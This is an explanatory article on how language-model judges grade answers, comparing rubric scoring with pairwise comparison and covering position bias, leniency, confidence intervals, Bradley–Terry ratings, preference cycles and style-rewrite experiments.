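# Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison for language-model judges, with confidence intervals for judge variation

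## Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs

Developers and researchers test a large language model (LLM) by giving it a set of questions and grading its answers. Often another language model, called the judge, does the grading, a practice usually known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The model under test, together with its settings, is called the system. In absolute scoring, which many papers call pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

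Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because a few lines of code can check the answers against the key. Open-ended questions are harder to grade. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, describes them as having many possible correct responses, often in areas where objective grading criteria are hard to define. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, so they can give a low score to a correct answer that uses different words. Expert human graders do better, but in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues describe their cost as a main bottleneck. In several of the cases they tested at RAND, a US research institute, a judge with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human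 graders and cost less than a thousandth as much.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is an answer and R is the result. In absolute scoring, n = 1, and in pairwise comparison, n = 2.

### One question through both methods

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. One system gives a plain answer:

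> Air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature. The pasta cooks in cooler water and needs more time.

Another system gives a more confident one:

> Pasta cooks more slowly in the mountains because the thin air draws heat out of it, not because of the boiling, since water always boils at 100 °C. It helps to keep the lid on and allow about a quarter more time than the packet says.

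The plain answer is correct. The confident answer gives some practical advice, but its explanation is based on a mistake, because water at 3,000 metres boils at roughly 90 °C.

For absolute scoring, the evaluator sends the judge each answer in a separate call. The prompt, with the question and one of the answers pasted in after it, might be:

> Grade this answer for factual accuracy from 1 to 5, where 5 means every claim is correct and 1 means the main claim is wrong. Explain the grade in a sentence or two, then give the number.

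For the confident answer, a competent judge would return something like this:

> The explanation depends on water always boiling at 100 °C. Water boils at a lower temperature when air pressure is lower, so the main claim is wrong. Score: 1.

The same prompt with the plain answer should produce a 5. The judge never receives both texts at once, and any comparison between the systems is calculated afterwards from their scores.

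For pairwise comparison, one prompt carries the question and both answers, with the labels A and B:

> Decide which of these two answers is better, considering accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. Ignore their order and length. Explain briefly, then finish with "A", "B" or "tie".

With the plain answer in place A, the output might be:

> Answer A gives the correct cause. Answer B adds useful cooking advice but explains the delay with a false claim. Verdict: A.

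A careful evaluator then runs the comparison again with the answers in the opposite order. The verdict should change from A to B. If it is still A, the judge chose based on position rather than content, an error researchers call position bias. A cautious rule is to count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and record a tie otherwise, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

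Over many questions, absolute scores give an average and pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. A win rate doesn't show whether either system is good, because a bad answer still wins if the other is worse. An average does, but two answers that both get a 4 look equal even if a reader would easily prefer one of them. Zheng and colleagues noted this weakness of absolute scoring and also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when an evaluator changes the judge. Dev and colleagues point out that sometimes there is no second answer for a pairwise comparison.

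### Origin in MT-Bench

Researchers were already using GPT-4 as a judge in early 2023, but Zheng and colleagues were the first to study the practice systematically. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scored six systems' answers one at a time and compared them in pairs, and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of the same answers.

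GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes on first-turn answers, excluding ties, whether it scored answers separately or compared them in pairs. The experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes when comparing pairs and 60% when scoring answers separately. The difference is partly because separate scores tie more often.

Absolute scoring takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of systems. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the post in which the research group LMSYS launched MT-Bench, covered 28 systems. Scoring 28 systems on 80 questions takes 2,240 judgments. Comparing all 378 pairs on the same questions takes 30,240 judgments, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. LMSYS published GPT-4's absolute scores, which ranged from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. It also published Elo ratings,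 a method from chess that turns wins and losses into a number, calculated from 42,000 pairwise votes by human users.

The judges and systems behind these figures are long out of date, but the methods are still in use. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) credits MT-Bench with making model judges the dominant way to evaluate open-ended text, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists both rubric scoring and pairwise comparison as current techniques. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a prompt template for a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, much like the 2023 prompt. Zheng and colleagues listed combining several qualities in one score as a limitation of their study, along with its neglect of safety.

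### A rubric with four criteria

A single overall score doesn't show why an answer received it. The plain answer about pasta might get a 7 because it lacks detail, and the confident one might get a 7 because good advice made up for a false explanation. A rubric is meant to prevent this by listing criteria, each naming one quality to grade, and describing what earns each mark. The following example has four criteria.

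| Criterion | What the judge grades | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the claims are true | 1 to 5 |
| Reasoning clarity | Whether each step follows from the last and a reader can follow it | 1 to 5 |
| Helpfulness | Whether the answer does what the user needs | 1 to 5 |
| Safety compliance | Whether the answer keeps to a written safety policy | Pass or fail |

For factual accuracy, the descriptions could be:

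- **5:** Every factual claim is correct.
- **3:** The claim that answers the question is correct, but a supporting claim is wrong.
- **1:** The claim that answers the question is wrong.

Scores of 2 and 4 are for cases in between. An answer fails on safety if it contains anything the policy forbids, and otherwise passes.

Under this rubric the plain answer might get 5 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, but only 3 for helpfulness because it explains the delay without saying what to do about it. The confident answer might get 1 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and 4 for helpfulness. It scores well on clarity because its argument is easy to follow, even though it is wrong. Both pass on safety.

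The descriptions need careful wording because vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments, according to Anthropic. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) take two rules from educational testing. Each criterion should measure one thing, which rules out "accurate and well-written", and each level should describe something a grader can observe. For example, a judge can check whether an answer cites at least three peer-reviewed sources, but "excellent research" is open to interpretation. Practice differs on whether to grade all the criteria at once. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion, whereas Dev and colleagues got their most accurate scores from a single rubric in one prompt.

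For factual questions, the evaluator can also give the judge a known correct answer. In the closest experiment in the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 judged with a reference answer it had worked out separately beforehand. On ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with the reference answer.

### Bias and variation

A judge's scores can be wrong because of bias or because of variation between repeats. Suppose that experts agree an answer deserves a 3, and two judges each grade it five times. A lenient judge gives 4 every time, so it has a bias of one point and no variation. An erratic judge gives 2, 4, 3, 2 and 4, which average 3, so its scores vary but have no bias. Averaging over repeats corrects the erratic judge's error, but the lenient judge's average stays at 4 however many times it grades the answer.

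Consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges across several benchmarks, reports that high consistency on repeats often hides severe position bias. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time the answers are shown in the same order. Zheng and colleagues give a milder example, in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. Detecting bias requires an outside reference, which is why NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

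Bias does not always distort a comparison between systems. If a lenient judge adds a point to every answer, the gap between two systems stays the same, as long as no scores are capped at the top of the scale. But a judge that adds the point only to some answers, such as long ones, gives the wordier system an unearned lead.

The most important sources of variation are the run, the judge and the questions. Evaluators need to know which sources a reported figure includes.

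Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give the same answer a different verdict each time it runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured this variation by having one judge grade the same material ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the full spread of the systems' scores, but about as large as the typical gap between systems next to each other in the ranking. To isolate the judge's variation, the evaluator has to keep the answer fixed, because a system that gets the same question twice will also write two different answers. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variation between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as the judge's own.

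Replacing the judge with another model also changes scores, and an evaluator can't tell by how much from repeated runs of the original judge. The questions, too, are usually a sample of the many more that the evaluator could have asked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The two can differ and need different calculations, as the trade publication ExecutiveGov explained in its account of the guidance.

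### Confidence intervals, coverage and intraclass correlation

A confidence interval is a range around a result that shows how far off the result could be by chance. Suppose a system averages 3.9 on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 4.2. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

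Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value in practice. A procedure labeled 95% can have much lower coverage if it leaves out a source of variation. Suppose the true value is the average score that a broad pool of judges would give, and the one judge in use is 0.2 points more lenient than the pool. With 100 questions and an interval of 0.3 points either way, the interval contains the true value about three times in four. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to 0.03 points either way and almost never contains the true value, because adding questions doesn't reduce the judge's leniency. The leniency acts as a bias within this evaluation but would show up as variation across evaluations with different judges.

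Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that confidence intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt had 93% coverage on a safety benchmark, while the usual intervals, which ignore both, had 80%. On ratings of political ideology, coverage fell from 93% to 49% when the intervals ignored both. *Pinned and Still Unstable* notes that almost no papers report intervals of any kind over judge variation.

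The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The ICC ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.9 and run-to-run variation contributes 0.3, the ICC is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so measurement error made up 42% and 23% of the variance, respectively. With that much noise, a single score of 9 for one answer and 8 for another is not reliable evidence that the first is better.

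An ICC depends on the answers as well as on the judge. If the same judge scores answers of nearly equal quality, so that their differences contribute only 0.1 to the variance, the ICC falls to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, even though the judge is as consistent as before. The ICC also doesn't detect bias. A judge that adds a point to every long answer on every run can even have a higher ICC, because the calculation counts the extra spread as a real difference between the answers.

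## Why scoring answers separately should remove some biases and not others

A judge's score reflects the quality of the answer and also the judge's own habits. Writing these influences as a sum shows which of them each method removes:

score = quality + leniency + style effect + noise

Quality is the score the answer deserves. Leniency is the amount the judge adds to every answer's score, and it is negative for a harsh judge. The style effect is what an answer's score gains from features that should not count, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is run-to-run variation.

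*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of this form, with separate effects for the judge, the system, the question and the answer's length. The model also includes an effect for each combination of judge and system, which captures self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Self-preference works like a style effect because it helps one answer and not another.

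Real scores are whole numbers, so the sum sets the odds of each score rather than the score itself. The many-facet Rasch model, developed for human examiners, sets these odds one step of the scale at a time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a version of it to model judges. In that version, the logarithm of the odds of getting the next score up rather than the current one is the answer's quality minus the judge's severity, the criterion's severity and a threshold for that step. If these are 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the step from 3 to 4, the result is 0.5, and a 4 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as a 3.

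### What a comparison cancels and what it adds

When a judge compares answers A and B, its preference depends on the difference between two such sums, plus two effects that arise only when both answers are in the prompt:

preference for A = difference in quality + difference in style effect + position effect + rival effect + noise

Leniency cancels out in a pairwise comparison because the judge adds the same amount to both answers. The position effect is position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. The rival effect is any change in how the judge rates one answer that comes from reading the other.

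Suppose a plain answer deserves 3.5 and a polished one deserves 3.0. The judge is lenient by 0.5 and adds another 0.8 for polish.

| | Plain answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Leniency | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Style effect | 0 | +0.8 |
| Score | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Separate scoring puts the worse answer ahead by 0.3, and both scores are too high. Suppose the same judge compares the two answers, with a bonus of 0.4 for whichever comes first and no rival effect. With the plain answer first, the preference for it is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.1, so it wins. With the polished answer first, the preference for the plain one is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.7, so it loses. The average preference over both orders is −0.3, the same gap as between the separate scores.

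Separate scoring removes the position effect, but an evaluator can also remove it from comparisons by running both orders and averaging. The effect is often large. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers changed places. Neither method removes the style effect or self-preference. In the same comparisons, judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

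The rival effect is harder to isolate. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a model that chose labels for short queries rather than grading answers. Adding another option to the list shifted the model's odds between the original two.

Seeing another answer can also help the judge. In the pasta example, a judge that misses the false claim about boiling water might catch it after reading the correct explanation next to it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise comparisons agreed better with humans for a similar reason, that each answer gives the judge something to compare the other with. It also cites work in which judges gave more weight to superficial traits such as length and tone when comparing answers, but were easier to fool with text designed to raise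 the score when scoring answers separately.

The sum above treats polish as worth 0.8 in both methods. If seeing two answers side by side makes polish more noticeable to the judge, separate scoring will reduce style bias without removing it. If it instead draws the judge's attention to content, pairwise comparison will show less style bias. Finding out which happens requires experiments that change an answer's style while keeping its quality fixed.

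### Leniency in practice

Judges differ a great deal in leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest scored 189 points below it. All 12 still correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's scores does not change the correlation. An evaluator who chose a judge by correlation alone would therefore miss the 219-point gap in leniency.

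A judge's leniency can also change when a provider updates the model. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. A team that made this switch between two evaluations could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the system being evaluated.

Subtracting one score from another removes a judge's leniency only if the judge is equally lenient towards every answer. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that, relative to human raters, judges were harsher towards strong essays than weak ones. This shrinks the score gap between a good system and a poor one, and correcting the average score cannot restore it.

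### From verdicts to strengths: the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise verdicts need a further step before they can rank many systems. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts how often one will beat another. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A's win rate against B depends only on the gap between their strengths. If the gap is zero, A wins 50% of the time. If A is stronger by 1.1, it wins about three times for every win by B, or 75% of the time, because e^1.1 is about 3. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding 10 to both strengths changes none of these figures, so a strength has meaning only relative to the other systems in the comparison.

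Software fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The model can include a position effect, as Dubois and colleagues do. If coming first adds 0.5 to a system's strength, a system that is 1.1 stronger than its opponent wins 83% of the time when its answer comes first and 65% when it comes second. But if the judge rewards polish and the model has no term for it, a system that writes polished answers gets a higher strength.

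Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.1 equals about 191 Elo points. Standard Elo updates ratings after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons, while Bradley–Terry uses all of them at once. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) developed a way to rate slanted language in texts and found that Bradley–Terry gave more accurate rankings than Elo in every setting they simulated.

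The basic model has no place for ties. One common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, do when they calculate win rates. Another is Davidson's extension, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, use to rank systems that generate hypotheses. It adds a third outcome with its own parameter θ:

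P(tie) = θ√(e^a e^b) / (e^a + e^b + θ√(e^a e^b))

The probabilities that A wins and that B wins have the same denominator, and their numerators are e^a and e^b. With θ = 1 and a gap of 1.1, A wins 52% of the time, ties 30% and loses the rest. A still wins three times as often as B, and ties become rarer as the gap grows.

### Why comparisons can go in circles

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Pairwise verdicts don't guarantee this, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best answer.

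A cycle does not require a careless judge. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves, gives an example with three candidates and three categories:

| Candidate | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose a candidate wins a comparison by being better in more categories. Then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, although all three averages are equal. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with categories in place of voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in language models' preferences may arise similarly, when a model switches between several individually consistent rankings and an evaluator pools the answers.

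Separate scoring prevents cycles only if the evaluator keeps one total per answer. Comparing systems by the number of criteria they win brings cycles back, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found them widespread in benchmark data that combined accuracy with efficiency measures. Treating small gaps as ties causes a related problem. If scores within 0.5 of each other count as equal, then 3.0 ties with 3.4 and 3.4 ties with 3.8, but 3.8 beats 3.0.

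Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often cycles occur on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. They took three systems at a time and had the judge compare each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the systems differed clearly in ability and 8% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23% regardless of the gap in ability. That is not much better than guessing, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

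Position bias was one cause of cycles in the judges' preferences. It affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and cycles were more common where the bias was stronger. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where all its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Allowing ties made cycles more frequent. Asking the judge to reason step by step also made them more frequent, even though it reduced position bias.

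Some newer judges do no better. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The rates also depend on whether researchers count triples or documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared summaries from eight systems for coherence. Only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but eight systems make 56 triples per document, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle.

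These cycles mostly disappear when an evaluator averages over many questions. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 systems, only smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, yet GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. Bradley–Terry cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives systems of equal strength equal chances against any opponent. In a perfect cycle of three systems, it gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. This matters little when ranking systems over hundreds of questions, but a cycle among answers to a single question leaves the choice of the best one undecided.

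### Levels, thresholds and weights

Absolute scoring lets an evaluator compare a system's score with a threshold. For example, a company might release a system only if its average score for factual accuracy is at least 4, a decision that a win rate can't support.

How accurately a pass threshold sorts answers depends on the judge's leniency. In Sunkavalli's study, with the threshold at 600 points, the harshest of the low-cost judges failed 56% of all essays despite their passing under the human reference. Correcting the judge's average error with 100 human-graded essays cut these wrongful failures to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

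Comparisons can also have a fixed standard if one competitor is a reference answer of known quality. Zhong and colleagues entered hypotheses drawn from expert documents as an anonymous competitor, which finished fourth out of 16. An evaluator could then require a system to beat the reference, but this sets only one threshold, and the result still includes any effect the competing answer has on the judgment.

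Scoring answers separately often fails to rank them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers tied. Zhong and colleagues found that average rubric scores for all their systems fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale, while pairwise ratings spread over hundreds of points. The two spreads are in different units, so we can't learn much about precision by comparing them, but the pairwise ratings closely matched the ranking by human experts.

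With a rubric, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the criteria. Take the four-criterion rubric, count a safety pass as 5 and a failure as 1, and give accuracy 40% of the weight and the other criteria 20% each:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted total | Total with safety override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fail | 4.2 | Rejected |
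| Safe answer | 4 | 4 | 3 | Pass | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The weighted total ranks the unsafe answer first because its high scores on the other criteria make up for the safety failure. Raising the weight on safety helps, but under this scheme a safe answer will always outrank an unsafe one only if safety has more than half the total weight. The other three criteria would then have little effect on the ranking. An override avoids this problem by rejecting any answer that fails on safety, whatever its other scores.

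The override makes mistakes about safety affect the results more. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of safe answers, the evaluation rejects those answers regardless of quality. Reporting the safety pass rate next to the average quality score makes such errors easier to spot. Pairwise comparison has no failing grade, so a judge that must choose will pick a winner even if both answers are unsafe. Evaluators who use pairwise comparison can check safety separately first.

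### Counting the calls

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank ten systems on one question. Scoring each answer once takes 10 calls to the judge. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so comparing all of them in both orders takes 90 calls. Using one system as a fixed baseline and comparing the other nine with it in both orders takes 18 calls.

| Method | Calls for 10 systems, 1 question | Calls for 10 systems, 500 questions |
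|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 10 | 5,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 90 | 45,000 |
| Fixed baseline, both orders | 18 | 9,000 |

Evaluating n systems takes n scores or n² − n comparisons, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each comparison also takes more computation than a score, because the judge has to read two answers. Separate scoring loses part of its advantage if the evaluator grades each criterion in its own call, since four criteria turn 10 calls into 40. Repeats add calls to either method. Gupta and Kumar used 3,840 calls for scoring and 40,320 for comparisons on the same summaries, partly because they ran each comparison three times.

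Comparing every system with one fixed baseline takes fewer judge calls, but the ranking then depends on which baseline is chosen. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems kept the same rank throughout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 baselines and found that the strongest and weakest systems were the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest system in the group, beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions couldn't be used to rank the other systems against each other. The ranking against o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for the best baseline, a mid-ranked system.

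Evaluators can also choose opponents as they go. Xu and colleagues match each new system with opponents of similar strength, so placing it on a leaderboard of 20 takes about 5 opponents rather than 19. Haak and Schaer simulated a judge that ranks ten texts in one call. Its ranking was slightly better than one from ordinary comparisons, at an eighth of the cost, but the simulation left out position bias, which could be worse in a list of ten than in a pair.

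### Averaging over the judge's score probabilities

Before a judge writes a score, it calculates a probability for each possible score. Normally the evaluator sees only one score, often the most likely one. If the judge's software makes the probabilities available, the evaluator can instead multiply each score by its probability and add the results to get a mean score.

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6, so using the mean breaks the tie with probabilities the judge has already produced.

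In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined this mean with a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. They measured how often a judge's separate scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts, including cases where only one method gave a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%.

The same idea works for comparisons. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Taking the most likely verdict from each order gives each answer one win, which a cautious evaluator records as a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 55%, a narrow win. Wang and colleagues found that most inconsistencies in ordering came from ties, and that combining probabilities this way, among other methods, reduced them. With the same judge, the share of small groups of answers with a cycle or a contradictory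 tie fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Averaging over probabilities reduces noise and ties, but it doesn't remove leniency or style effects. If a judge's probabilities are shifted up by a point for polished answers, the mean scores for those answers will also be a point too high. The method also works less well when the judge explains its reasoning before scoring, because the probabilities then depend on the particular explanation. In that case, or when the provider hides the probabilities, the evaluator can run the judge several times and average the scores, though this takes more calls.

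## Experiments that change an answer's style but not its quality

If polished answers win most of their comparisons, the judge may be rewarding polish, or the polished answers may be better. Collecting more pairwise verdicts doesn't settle which. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved this for a Bradley–Terry model with a style term in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Let θ be an answer's quality, let x be 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one, and let c be the judge's bonus for polish. The verdicts depend only on each answer's total, θ + cx. Subtracting 0.8 from the bonus and adding 0.8 to the quality of every polished answer therefore changes none of the predicted win rates. Even with 26 times as many comparisons, the researchers learned nothing more about c.

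Researchers can measure the bonus a judge gives for style by having it compare two versions of an answer with the same content but different styles. The versions are equal in quality, so if the judge consistently prefers one regardless of order, the preference must come from style.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment with both methods. They tested three changes of style: making answers more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering. Their judges were four open-weight models, one small and one large from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In comparisons, a judge could choose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of the answers. In absolute scoring, it graded each answer from 1 to 7. Both prompts told the judge to ignore length.

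Half of the study used 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a few lines of code can check. Each prompt combines a question with three formatting rules. An example is a request for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. The judge had to grade only how well an answer followed the rules.

The other half used answers from MT-Bench, where code can't check quality, so the researchers measured changes in the judge's own preferences. The judge first chose between two original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles and was told to keep every fact and figure, including the wrong ones. For example, one system's answer to an arithmetic puzzle was that 15 people got on a bus, when the correct number is 38. In the assertive version, it is "indisputable" that 15 people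 boarded. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

| Style added to the losing answer | Flips with separate scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

All four judges flipped more often in comparisons (32 to 38%) than in absolute scores (9 to 10%). Larger judges were not reliably better. In comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipped more often than the 3-billion one, but the larger Qwen flipped less often than the smaller one.

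Some of these flips probably have nothing to do with style. Some answers will have lost only narrowly, and even a neutral rewrite would make a few of them win. o3-mini may also have made clumsy answers from weak systems easier to follow. A control group of plain paraphrases would show how many flips come from rewriting alone, but Tripathi and colleagues describe none. Without one, 35% is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of style in these comparisons. These other causes are less likely to explain the difference between the methods, because both judged the same kinds of rewrites.

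Keeping quality fixed is also hard in practice. One of the formatting prompts asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year and forbids the words "yes" and "no". Tripathi and colleagues present the assertive answer as following the rules as well as the original does, but it uses "no" twice, in "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". The original is therefore the better answer, and a judge that gave both the same score would be wrong.

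### Whether a coarse scale only looks robust

On the formatting prompts, the judges also graded pairs in which both answers were meant to follow all three rules, so the right verdict was a tie. Depending on the judge, absolute scoring produced ties in 85 to 93% of cases and pairwise comparison in 2 to 7%. Tripathi and colleagues take this as evidence that absolute scoring resists the influence of style. But a scale with few possible scores could produce the same ties even if the judge preferred the restyled answer.

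Suppose a judge would rate two answers 4.3 and 3.9 if it could use fractions, and rewriting the weaker answer in a more assertive style raises its rating by 0.5, to 4.4. In a pairwise comparison, the judge would now prefer the rewritten answer. With whole-number scores, both answers get a 4 before and after the rewrite, so the scores would not reveal the style effect or a real improvement of the same size.

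The scale's upper limit adds to the problem. An answer that follows every rule deserves 7 out of 7, so a judge that favors a confident tone cannot score it any higher. Two answers that follow every rule would often tie even if the judge strongly favored confidence.

It is also unclear why the scores tied so often. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and two such averages are rarely identical. Either the judges were almost certain of a single mark or the researchers rounded the results. If they rounded, the unrounded scores could show whether the ties hid a smaller effect of style.

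Newer judges do give equal scores to answers they can tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same pairs directly, it called a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of these pairs when it compared them directly. Its accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with similar reference ratings to 94% for pairs whose ratings were far apart.

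*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers adjusted a model so that its answers emphasized particular values more. The adjusted answers won 55 to 65% of comparisons, but the strength of the adjustment explained less than 3% of the variance in scores from 0 to 10.

A judge that rarely declares ties may still judge poorly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, judges picked winners on questions where their separate scores barely differed, and often picked a different winner when asked again. Wang and colleagues found that moving from a 5-point scale to a 100-point scale only slightly reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons, by about 5 percentage points at most.

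An experiment on style also needs real differences in quality, because a judge whose scores don't change with style may be insensitive to quality too. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had six judges score 600 research ideas, each in 15 versions. Some versions changed only the style, some added or removed substance, and one was a neutral paraphrase that served as a control. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, also received a list of related papers, it gave nearly everything the same score. It therefore looked extremely robust to style, which moved its scores by only 0.08 points on average compared with the paraphrase, but it also almost never scored a stronger version of an idea above a weaker one.

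Two of the general-purpose judges show a milder form of the same trade-off. Without background papers, style moved the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 0.31 points and those of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B by 0.78. But Qwen3.5-4B scored the stronger version higher in 86% of cases, while Qwen3.5-27B did so in only 51%. An evaluator who chose between them only on resistance to style would pick Qwen3.5-27B, which was worse at recognising substance.

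### Answers that break the rules

Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test of this kind. For each formatting prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three rules and others meant to break one, two or three of them. The researchers then made the rule-breaking answers more assertive and tested whether the two larger judges ranked the correct answer above the faulty one.

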